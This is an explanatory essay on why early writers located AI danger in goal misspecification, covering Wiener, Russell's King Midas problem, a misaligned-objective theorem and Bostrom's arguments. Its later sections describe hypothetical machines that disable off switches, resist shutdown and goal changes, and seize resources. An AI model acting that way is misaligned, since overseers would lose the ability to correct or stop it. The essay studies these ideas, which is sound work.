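# Goal specification as the early explanation of AI danger, and why it led to funding research

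## What does it mean to say where the danger of AI comes from?

Between 1960 and 2014, a small number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers argued that very capable machines could do catastrophic harm. The best known of them gave much the same reason, which was that such a machine pursues its goal exactly as its makers wrote it, and people are bad at writing down what they want. The argument runs from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its central steps don't involve companies or governments. Many of the people it persuaded later funded technical research, and few pressed for laws. It is an open question how far their explanation of the danger led them to that choice.

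An invented case shows why the explanation might matter. Suppose an electricity company puts an AI system in charge of a regional grid and tells it to minimize unplanned outages. In a cold January, demand exceeds supply. Outages announced an hour ahead do not count as unplanned, so the system schedules one long cut after another in the districts with the worst wiring. The figure for unplanned outages stays near zero, but several hundred people die of cold.

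An engineer tells the inquiry that the system had the wrong goal. The company wanted its customers to have heat and light, but it gave the system a number as a proxy for that. A former manager says the company rushed, running three weeks of trials instead of the planned six months because a competitor was about to win the contract. Both explanations are true, since nobody would have died from the power cuts if the goal had been right, however short the trials, and a full winter of trials would probably have let somebody notice what the system was doing.

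If the engineer's account matters most, it makes sense to fund research on how to state a goal correctly, or how a machine might learn one. If the manager's matters most, the region needs minimum trial periods, a licensing authority and a law that makes the company pay. The choice depends largely on whether a patient company would have found the fault. In a power grid, it probably would have. The early writers were much less hopeful about the machine they had in mind, which could outthink its testers.

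A few terms recur in their work. An *objective*, or goal, is the quantity or outcome a machine chooses its actions to achieve, such as few unplanned outages in the example. *Optimization* is the search among possible actions for those that score highest on the objective. *Goal misspecification* is a mismatch between a machine's objective and what its makers want. A *superintelligence* is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Under that definition, a system that serves its owner perfectly but harms everyone else can count as aligned,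 and specifying its goal better would not remove that danger.

### Diagnosis, remedy and call to action

Sociologists who study protest have a vocabulary for the step from the engineer's account to a policy. David Snow and Robert Benford divided a movement's message into three tasks in 1988, and Benford and Snow (2000), *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, restated the division in a review of the research that followed. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for achieving it. Motivational framing calls people to action, moving them "from the balcony to the barricades". A movement needs motivational framing as well as the other two because agreement about causes and solutions "does not automatically produce corrective action" (Snow and Benford 1988, quoted in Ciurel 2018).

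The early writers on AI were a loose circle of academics, self-taught authors and donors, not a protest movement. The division between an account of the danger and a view about what to do is still useful for understanding them, because their readers tend to accept the two together.

Benford and Snow thought that a group's diagnosis of a problem was connected to the remedies it favored. Some studies suggested that the diagnosis narrows the range of remedies that members find "reasonable", though Benford and Snow added that this remained an empirical question. Their best illustration, which is close to the AI case, is the peace groups of the 1980s. These groups agreed that nuclear weapons threatened everyone but quarreled bitterly over the main cause. They variously blamed runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, a general decline in morality, an outdated system of states, or one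 or both of the superpowers. A group that blamed the defense industry had an opponent and a place to protest, which a group that blamed runaway technology lacked.

But their review also describes people who agreed on the problem and chose different remedies. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States split into abolitionists, who wanted to end the punishment altogether, and litigators, who worked to save their clients one at a time. A shared view of what is wrong does not always determine the remedy, so explaining why the early AI writers favored research requires looking for other influences too.

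Benford and Snow found that almost all movements seeking political or economic change point to an injustice, meaning some authority whose conduct people come to see as wrong. Many religious and self-help movements do not, so they found little support for the sociologist William Gamson's claim that every movement does. An account of AI danger in which everybody means well can therefore be a basis for collective effort, but on this evidence it is an unusual one for a political campaign.

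### Four causal stories

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone asked how a misfortune becomes a problem that people expect officials to solve. Stone argued that somebody has to tell a story that presents the misfortune as a matter of human control instead of fate. Stone sorted these stories by whether a human purpose directly guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

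The table shows the four combinations. The middle examples come from *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of a public administration textbook, and the last column retells the blackout.

| Story | Action | Result | Textbook example | The blackout, told this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Unguided | Unintended | Hurricanes and floods | Ice broke a sensor and the system misread the grid |
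| Mechanical | Unguided | Intended | Officials who apply a rule to the letter | Someone wanted those districts dark and the system carried it out |
| Intentional | Guided | Intended | Cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm | The company knew the system would cut off homes and sold it anyway |
| Inadvertent | Guided | Unintended | A school reform that led teachers to "teach to the test" | The engineers chose an objective that left out warmth |

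A misspecified goal belongs in the last row, because the engineers acted on purpose and nobody wanted the deaths. An AI system executing its objective also looks like a mechanical cause, a category Stone reserved for things with "no will of their own" that humans design or program. But in a mechanical story the humans behind the machine want what it produces, and in the blackout they wanted only the program. The school reform in the table is a case of goal misspecification without a computer. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 set out to close gaps in achievement and emphasized reading and mathematics, and schools responded by cutting back on art, history and music.

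*Advocates' Use of Science*, a set of notes for an MIT class on environmental policy, warns students that the boundaries between Stone's types are fuzzy. In the manager's account, for example, a company that cuts its trials short without knowing of any fault is careless, which is still inadvertence. If a memo proves that the company did know, the story moves to the intentional row, even though the machine is the same. The notes also repeat the point of Stone's that matters most here, which is that any harm has a long line of causes, people choose which one to address, and each choice places the responsibility and the burden of reform on someone different. Choosing the objective puts the burden on researchers, while choosing the shortened trials puts it on the company and its regulator.

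Stories of this kind can change while the harm stays the same. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, found that reporters in the first years after the vaccine treated measles as an accident of nature. Later they wrote about parents who did not understand vaccination and politicians who did not foresee the effects of budget cuts, and later still about people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. The study also gives reason to be cautious about linking diagnosis to remedy. Stone had associated intentional stories with conservatives, but as the newspapers moved toward such stories, vaccination policy moved in what the study calls a liberal direction, with a larger role for the federal government.

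### The careful builder

In its strongest form, the early diagnosis is that the danger remains whoever builds the machine, even if they are not greedy, hasty or malicious. It would still be there if the hurried electricity company were replaced by a patient one, or by a charity whose staff want nothing but good. The argument is that any objective a builder gives a machine will omit something that people value, because nobody can list everything they value. A machine that is good at optimization searches much more widely than its makers did, and some of the actions that score highest will sacrifice whatever the objective omits. If the machine is also superintelligent, people cannot rely on noticing in time or on being able to switch it off.

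The standard illustrations make the same point with well-meant tasks. Burden et al. mention an order to cure cancer that ends in forced experiments on people, and an order to solve world hunger that ends with the machine killing the hungry. These are thought experiments, and they don't show how likely such a failure is. They also assume a machine that always acts to get the highest score on its objective. Burden et al. point out that humans do not obviously behave like this, and they leave open whether a superintelligence would.

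"The same danger" is also ambiguous. It may mean that care does not remove the danger, or that care does not even reduce it. The weaker reading is enough to show that good intentions are not enough and that somebody must solve a technical problem. Only the stronger reading would make the builder's conduct irrelevant, and it is hard to believe, because a careful builder who does not know how to write a safe objective can at least wait until someone finds out. A builder has more to lose by waiting when a competitor will not wait, so the conduct of companies and governments matters even to someone who accepts every step of the argument about goals.

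### Difficulty, blame and regulation

Much confusion about the early account comes from conflating three claims. The first is an engineering claim, that nobody yet knows how to give a very capable machine the right objective. The second is a moral claim, that no actor is at fault for the danger. The third is a political claim, that no actor should have to obey special rules. The argument about the careful builder supports the first claim but does not establish the other two.

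Technical difficulty can even increase blame. If no engineer knows how to make a certain kind of dam hold, a firm that builds one above a town has less of an excuse than a firm that makes an ordinary mistake. Regulation doesn't require someone to blame, since governments write building codes because of earthquakes. And when a company is to blame, courts and customers may punish it under existing laws. Someone who moves from "this is technically hard" to "pay for research and leave the law alone" therefore needs further premises, such as claims about what laws can achieve or when they become useful.

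Ordinary observers tend to see an AI's developer as a cause of the harm it does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged who had caused harm in cases involving AI. They assigned more causation and blame to the human than to the AI, even when both had made the same decision. They also gave the developer a strong causal role, which lowered the share they gave to the human user. The experiments measured people's perceptions, not who is actually responsible. Still, an explanation of AI danger that omits the developer goes against the way people commonly assign causes.

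Specialists also divide less neatly than their critics suppose, and by 2023, at least, a person could believe that alignment is hard and still blame the firms. In March of that year, nine years after *Superintelligence* came out, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The quarrel that followed prompted the essay *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), which describes two stereotyped camps, one that regards the problem as technical and sees the future as partly driven by economic forces, and another that regards it as social and holds the builders fully accountable. The essay argues that actual people fit these descriptions badly, because members of both supposed camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both think that technology companies usually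 fail to take their responsibilities seriously.

### Writers and organizations, 1960 to 2015

Burden et al. describe most thinking about the problem before 2000 as speculation, and place the more mathematical work in the following decade. Organizations working on the problem appeared at about the same time. The four listed here were research institutes, charities or grant-makers, and none had the power to make rules.

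- **1960:** Wiener publishes a warning about automation in the journal *Science*.
- **1965:** I. J. Good, a British statistician, describes an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself.
- **1993:** Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularizes the word "singularity" for the upheaval that such machines might bring.
- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim is to build a safe advanced AI itself; only later does it turn to the safety problems that anyone's advanced AI would pose.
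- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **2008:** Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, publishes a paper on the "drives" that goal-seeking machines would tend to develop.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute announces its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. (Burden et al. put the change in 2012.)
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. The physicist Max Tegmark and others found the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, takes that name. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, begins to warn the public about misstated goals.
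- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute awards its first grants for AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy adds money to the round.

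## What is the King Midas problem?

In the Greek story, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold. His food turns to gold too, and he starves. Stuart Russell named an AI problem after him, which is that a machine may deliver exactly what its makers asked for when they wanted something else. The engineer's explanation of the blackout describes one case of this problem. Norbert Wiener had published most of the idea by 1960, before Russell named it.

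### The factory, the war game and the monkey's paw

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, first argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody has put into it, from which people concluded that a machine must always stay under its maker's control. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by features such as the pieces gained and the mobility of those left, and between games it used its record to adjust how much each feature counted. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

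The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had already imagined machines taking control of mankind. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, writes that Wiener distinguished the industrial machines of Butler's day, which had only power, from the intelligent machines of his own, which had begun to do some thinking and communicating.

Wiener then described several cases in which a machine or magic carries out an order to the letter. A factory owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An army wants a learning machine to decide when to launch its missiles. The army cannot train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so the machine has to learn from a war game whose rules define victory. If those rules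 differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. An official then arrives from the factory where his son works, reports that the machinery has killed the son, and offers £200 in consolation.

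In these cases, the order leaves out something that matters, such as the sale of the bottles or the life of the son, and nobody can step in before the harm happens. Wiener expected merely "unsatisfactory" results when people incompletely state the purpose they share with a machine. The danger comes when the machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene in time. In that case they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

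An operator who has an off switch may still not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. The owner of the bottle factory could have shut it down on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he should. The argument also applies to machines that are not superintelligent, because a machine no cleverer than its operator but much faster can finish a job before anyone understands how it went about it. In the blackout, the engineer pointed to the incomplete objective and the manager to the lost chance to intervene, and Wiener's argument depends on both.

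Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, disagreed in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. That is true of the bottle factory, but it doesn't help the owner, because the bottles followed from the owner's request for maximum productivity.

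### Gadget worshipers

Wiener still did not excuse the people in charge. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He had worried about machines that learn since at least 1949, when he wrote in an essay that Vice later quoted that whatever independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

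Wiener was harsher in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book with a preface dated August 1963. He described some engineers and managers as gadget worshipers, who admire machines for being quick and accurate and never talking back. He suspected that they also wanted to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions by leaving them to a device that seems objective. He compared this to the blank cartridges that armies mix in with a firing squad's live ones, and expected the official who pushed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way. In his view, using automation for personal profit or to unleash nuclear war was a sin, which he proposed to call sorcery.

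The book also returns to the wish for £200, this time to describe people who have a motive to misspecify the goal, and it accuses the arms industry of being among them. Wiener reasoned that if nuclear war is utterly self-destructive, generals lose much of their purpose and missile companies lose an ideal market, in which customers can use each product only once, while people who assume it would do little incidental damage look like patriots. So when somebody writes the war game from which the machine will learn, many people will ask for the £200 and "forget to mention that the son should survive".

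The 1960 article doesn't mention the missile companies, so readers who know only that article can miss this side of Wiener. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on Less Wrong, notes how strongly the article overlaps with the themes of that forum, where people concerned about AI gathered. It picks out the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice. But even the article ends with a warning about conduct, in which Wiener called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

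Wiener's remedies relied more on people than on a perfect statement of the goal. He had limited faith in failsafe devices, which do little unless someone has already recognized the danger. For machine translation and medical diagnosis, he wanted a human expert to correct the machine throughout the process, so that mistakes would be found before the end. Wiener, who blamed profiteers, officials and generals as groups if not by name, also called for research in the form of an "independent study of systems involving both human and mechanical elements".

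### Russell's sentence

Wiener had no mathematical description of the problem. Russell (2014) gave a brief one in *Of myths and moonshine*, written in November 2014 for a debate on Edge.org, a website where scientists answer one another's essays. He considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

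The extremes arise because the objective gives no weight to the variables it omits. If cutting one of them frees money, time or space for something inside the objective, the cut raises the score, and so does the next one, so the optimizer keeps cutting until it reaches a physical limit. Russell is right to say "often", because the optimizer gains nothing by changing an omitted variable that doesn't compete with the others for anything.

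In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay under debate, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) asked readers to imagine cheap 3D-printed drones that kill people, sent out either by teenagers or terrorists, or by an AI. The deaths are the same either way, so Lanier blamed the drones rather than the AI. He thought talk of runaway algorithms let people in technology avoid a "profoundly uncomfortable political problem", which is how a society stops people from doing harm with such devices. This is a good argument about weapons, since controls on the drones would help no matter who or what directed them. It is weaker against the Midas problem, because a bottle factory or a power grid can also do harm under a machine's control, and nobody wants to get rid of those.

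Russell kept the comparison in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he quotes Wiener's 1960 sentence about being sure of the purpose and follows it with Midas. He complains that AI, economics, statistics, control theory and operations research all study how to achieve an objective but have little to offer on how to choose one.

Russell's quotation uses an ellipsis in place of Wiener's explanation that people cannot intervene because the machine acts so fast. A little later in the essay, he argues instead that a superintelligent machine would disable its off switch, since it cannot achieve an objective once somebody has switched it off. Russell therefore sees the objective itself as leading to the loss of control if the machine is clever enough, whereas Wiener treated a wrong purpose and a lack of control as separate misfortunes.

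The phrase "King Midas problem" comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on one of its chapters, Russell blames the problem on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that people cannot state the objective completely and correctly, and cannot foresee the harm that a machine with superhuman abilities would do on a global scale by pursuing a wrong one. His present-day example is the social media algorithm that learns to get more clicks by manipulating what users want. He calls the standard model "simply bad engineering" and wants to replace it with machines that stay uncertain about human values and learn them from what people do.

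Russell thus blames a convention among researchers. He was scathing about colleagues who dismissed the risk, but he mostly faulted their reasoning, and correcting it is a job for people who design AI systems. He did not think science was beyond control. In his earlier essay, he recalled that biologists at a 1975 workshop in Asilomar, California, had decided that genetically engineering humans would be a bad idea. He added that nobody was arguing for limits on AI research when he wrote it.

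### Three goods and a budget of ten

An invented example makes Russell's sentence precise. A town has 10 million to spend on roads, schools and clean water. Call the amounts a, b and c, in millions, so that a + b + c can be at most 10. The true value of a plan to the residents is ln a + ln b + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra million spent on a good adds less value than the one before. The value also falls without limit as spending on any good approaches zero, since no amount of roads makes up for having no water. The town has a machine allocate the budget, but whoever writes the objective leaves out water, so the machine's score is ln a + ln b.

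| Plan | Roads (a) | Schools (b) | Water (c) | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 4 of the budget unspent | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Spare money goes to roads and schools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| Best plan for the residents | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 3.61 |
| Machine cuts water to 0.16 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 0.16 | 3.19 | 1.35 |
| Machine cuts water to 0.01 | 4.995 | 4.995 | 0.01 | 3.22 | −1.39 |

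The score rises with each row. The true value also rises at first, because the machine is spending money that had been unspent. The true value rises slightly more as some of the water money moves to roads and schools, and then it falls. When water is down to 0.16, the residents are a little worse off than before they had the machine. At 0.01 they are much worse off, and there is no limit to how much more they could lose.

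Most of that loss comes between the last two rows, where the score goes up by only 0.03 and the true value drops by 2.74. If the machine had followed the same path and stopped at three-quarters of the highest possible score, it would have left the residents almost exactly at their best plan. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose limiting a machine's optimization power to reduce the risk from a misspecified objective. A trial can also mislead. A town that watched the machine go only from the first row to the second would see both figures improve, and might well give it a larger budget.

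This arithmetic doesn't depend on the builder's motives. It depends only on what people value, which of those things the objective leaves out, and the budget they all draw on. Theaqueous money runs out just as fast whether the person who wrote the objective was well-meaning or corrupt. Motives matter only in explaining why the objective left out water, or why nobody stopped the machine in time.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

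Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens in general. Both were at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy was among their funders. Their model has a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective, the proxy, mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. It rests on these assumptions:

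- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A constraint limits which states of the world are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions, and never changes.
- The robot alters the world gradually and continues until the proxy is as high as it can go, or rises forever if it has no ceiling.

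A preliminary result is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score, so the state would not be final. Under these assumptions, unmentioned attributes always go to extremes, whereas Russell said only that they often do. The final state may still be tolerable if the lowest possible values are not very low.

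The main theorem is that optimizing the proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, if two conditions hold. This is true whichever attributes the proxy mentions and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The first condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this loosely as meaning that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition is that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Compactness is also necessary. Without it, a robot can maximize some incomplete proxy while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

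The town meets both conditions when each good is measured by its logarithm, which puts having no water infinitely far down the scale. The town can spend at most 10 on any good, and a plan of a given value must include at least a minimum amount of every good.

The theorem applies largely because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a slight increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. The theorem applies if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and approaches zero as the attribute grows, if utility and constraint use each add up across attributes, and if a further unit of an attribute always uses up a non-negligible amount of the constraint.

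The paper's own example is a website that ranks content for its users. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement. In the calculation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it began, and the same thing eventually happens with any other pair of attributes in the objective. The numbers are invented, like those in the town example, so they are not evidence about any actual website. The theorem also describes only the long run, without specifying how soon the harm occurs, so a weak optimizer might never reach that stage.

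### Where the theorem stops applying

Changing an assumption can remove the result. Suppose a law requires the town to spend at least 1 on water. The machine then stops at a = b = 4.5 and c = 1, where the true value is 3.01, which is below that of the best plan but well above the starting value of 1.39. The objective is as wrong as before, but the law limits the damage. This solution requires somebody to know that water needs protecting, and a legislator may overlook the same things as a programmer.

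Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the score is then a gain for the person. In the town, this robot would keep water at 4 and stop at the second row of the table, where the true value is 3.58 out of a possible 3.61. Such a robot would be hard to build, because it would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down.

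The most important exception for the early account is a person who can change the objective over time. At regular intervals this person looks at the state of the world, then switches the robot off, leaves the proxy alone or replaces it. This alone does not guarantee a benefit, because in the worst case the robot destroys an enormous amount of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also require the robot to be efficient, meaning that it may reduce an unmentioned attribute only to increase one in the proxy, and may not waste anything. The person then builds the proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. For small changes, a higher score now means a real improvement, and after a while the person chooses again. In the town, once water had fallen below its fair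 share of 3.33, another dollar would do more good there than on roads, so a council reviewing the objective would add water to it.

This guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews and does not hinder the person from changing the objective. Wiener's machine, which acts too fast for anyone to stop, fails the first condition, and Russell's machine, which disables its off switch, fails the second.

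The theorem thus supports the argument about the careful builder only if the builder writes one incomplete objective and then leaves it alone. It doesn't cover a builder who works slowly, keeps watch and revises the objective. The arithmetic leaves out how companies behave, but their behavior still matters because it affects whether the objective stays fixed, as the theorem assumes.

### Goodhart's law and incomplete contracts

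Economists have long known of a similar problem. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. People now usually shorten Goodhart's law to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The American schools that taught to the test fit Goodhart's law and Russell's sentence about k of n variables equally well.

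In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose work Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, distinguished four failures that the law covers. Choosing whatever scores highest also favors lucky errors in the measurement. A relation between measure and goal that holds under ordinary conditions may break down at the extremes. Raising a measure directly may do nothing for the goal if the two were merely correlated. And people who know the measure may game it. The town comes closest to the breakdown at extremes, since its score followed the residents' welfare only while there was spare money. The score measures roads and schools perfectly and nobody has gamed it, so the Midas problem can arise even when everything the objective mentions is measured correctly.

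*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract. In both cases, someone has to translate goals into terms that will guide another party's behavior, and some of the goals get left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list reasons why contracts between people stay incomplete: honest mistakes, terms that are hard to enforce, and the effort of thinking everything through and writing it down. A builder can choose how much of that effort to make. The early writers assumed that no amount of effort would produce a complete list of goals. That is plausible for everything humanity values, but much less plausible for a bottle factory, whose owner only needed to add a line about sales.

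### Would a clever machine be so literal?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that these scenarios refute themselves. One example is an AI that floods a town while maintaining the water level behind a dam. For this to happen, people would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it. The machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet "wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker holds that weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means in context are part of intelligence, so an engineer could not forget to install them.

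Russell's best answer to the charge of misunderstanding comes from his reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the machine may well be aware of them but will not count them as problems, because they affect things that people value and that its objective omits: "They are none of its concern." The machine in the town could predict every resident's thirst to the hour, and its score would still be ln a + ln b. Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal is the general form of this reply.

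The reply works for a machine with a fixed score. It is weaker for the stories about wishes, in which a genie or a talisman hears an ordinary sentence and has to interpret it. If engineers built a machine to do whatever its user means, it would use its intelligence to interpret requests, and a more intelligent machine would take them less literally. Pinker is right about such a machine, but somebody must first make it actually optimize for "do what the user means", which is another objective to specify.

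Pinker's point about testing is harder to answer with arithmetic. He notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics and kept changing rules and designs. Russell answered that the same culture of safety had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He added that when this culture works, it is because people point out how things might fail, as he was doing with the standard model. Wiener worried more specifically that people can correct a machine only if they can inspect its work before it reaches the final goal, and the town's short trial would have found nothing wrong.

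But accident statistics come from accidents that societies survive and study. Pinker's confidence seems reasonable for machines as slow and stoppable as a bottle factory. Doubting it for more capable machines requires believing either that no practical test would reveal the fault or that somebody will skip the test. The second belief is about people. Pinker closes by quoting an earlier book in which Wiener wrote that the danger came "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". Pinker finds this encouraging, because free societies have laws, norms and institutions to guide what people make of their machines. Wiener, who thought many of his contemporaries wanted a machine to blame, meant it as a warning.

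## Why did Superintelligence say that human values are hard to load into a machine?

Like Russell, Bostrom (2014) imagined a machine that understands its makers perfectly well but has a different goal from the one they meant to give it. *Superintelligence* argues that the right goal is hard to install and that people would struggle to correct a wrong one later.

The philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the book's argument for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology. It goes roughly as follows:

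1. High intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources, stay switched on and keep its goal as it is.
3. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
4. People are made of resources that the machine could use, and depend on others that it could take.
5. A superintelligence whose goal is even slightly wrong could therefore destroy humanity, and nobody would get a second attempt.

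Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not apply when a person can keep reviewing and revising the objective. Steps 2 and 3 are Bostrom's reasons for thinking that this person would lose that ability.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the first step the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a means to something else. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. Under that definition the thesis is fairly modest, since a method for finding good plans can be used for any goal. A machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi.

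Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so Bostrom needed a separate argument, about how hard it is to specify human values, to show that engineers who try to build a benevolent machine will probably fail. He thought a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one whose goal is human welfare.

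### A chess robot that resists being switched off

The second step comes from *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves, guard their goals from modification and seek resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's 2008 talk in Memphis, makes the case with a robot programmed only to play chess, not to fear death or to steal. If somebody unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess, so an action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own measure. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into other machines. If somebody altered its goal, its future self would stop pursuing chess, so it has a reason to prevent that too.

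The argument was simple enough for Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, but it angered some of his audiences. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled people standing up at his lectures, red in the face, to shout objections.

Bostrom generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out tax returns without having a drive to do so, because it avoids trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

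The thesis therefore doesn't depend on an aggressive machine. Pinker, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 12*, complained that stories of AI taking over project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That is a fair criticism of many films, but it doesn't apply to the chess robot, which would resist being unplugged even though it has no goal of dominating anyone.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, makes a better objection, that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves the program searches. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which have no representation of a plug and cannot plan to protect it. Omohundro's argument applies only to a machine that models the real world, including itself, and chooses among actions in it.

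Even for such machines, the thesis describes a tendency. Omohundro defined the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer might be able to counteract them. Bostrom added that an agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, and that one facing rivals of similar power might find it wasteful to seek more resources. He worried most about a superintelligence without rivals.

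### Paperclips and the treacherous turn

Bostrom's best-known example is older than the book. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He attributed this outcome to "a well-meaning team of programmers" who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. In the same passage he described another failure, in which the creators deliberately build a superintelligence that serves only themselves. This second failure is less famous, although specifying the goal perfectly would not prevent it.

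The 2003 paper also explains why the programmers might not get to correct their mistake. Bostrom thought that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, which people now call a fast takeoff. The resulting machine could be unrivaled and able to block any attempt to interfere with its goal. In *Superintelligence* he also discussed rival projects racing one another, but the paperclip story needs only one project.

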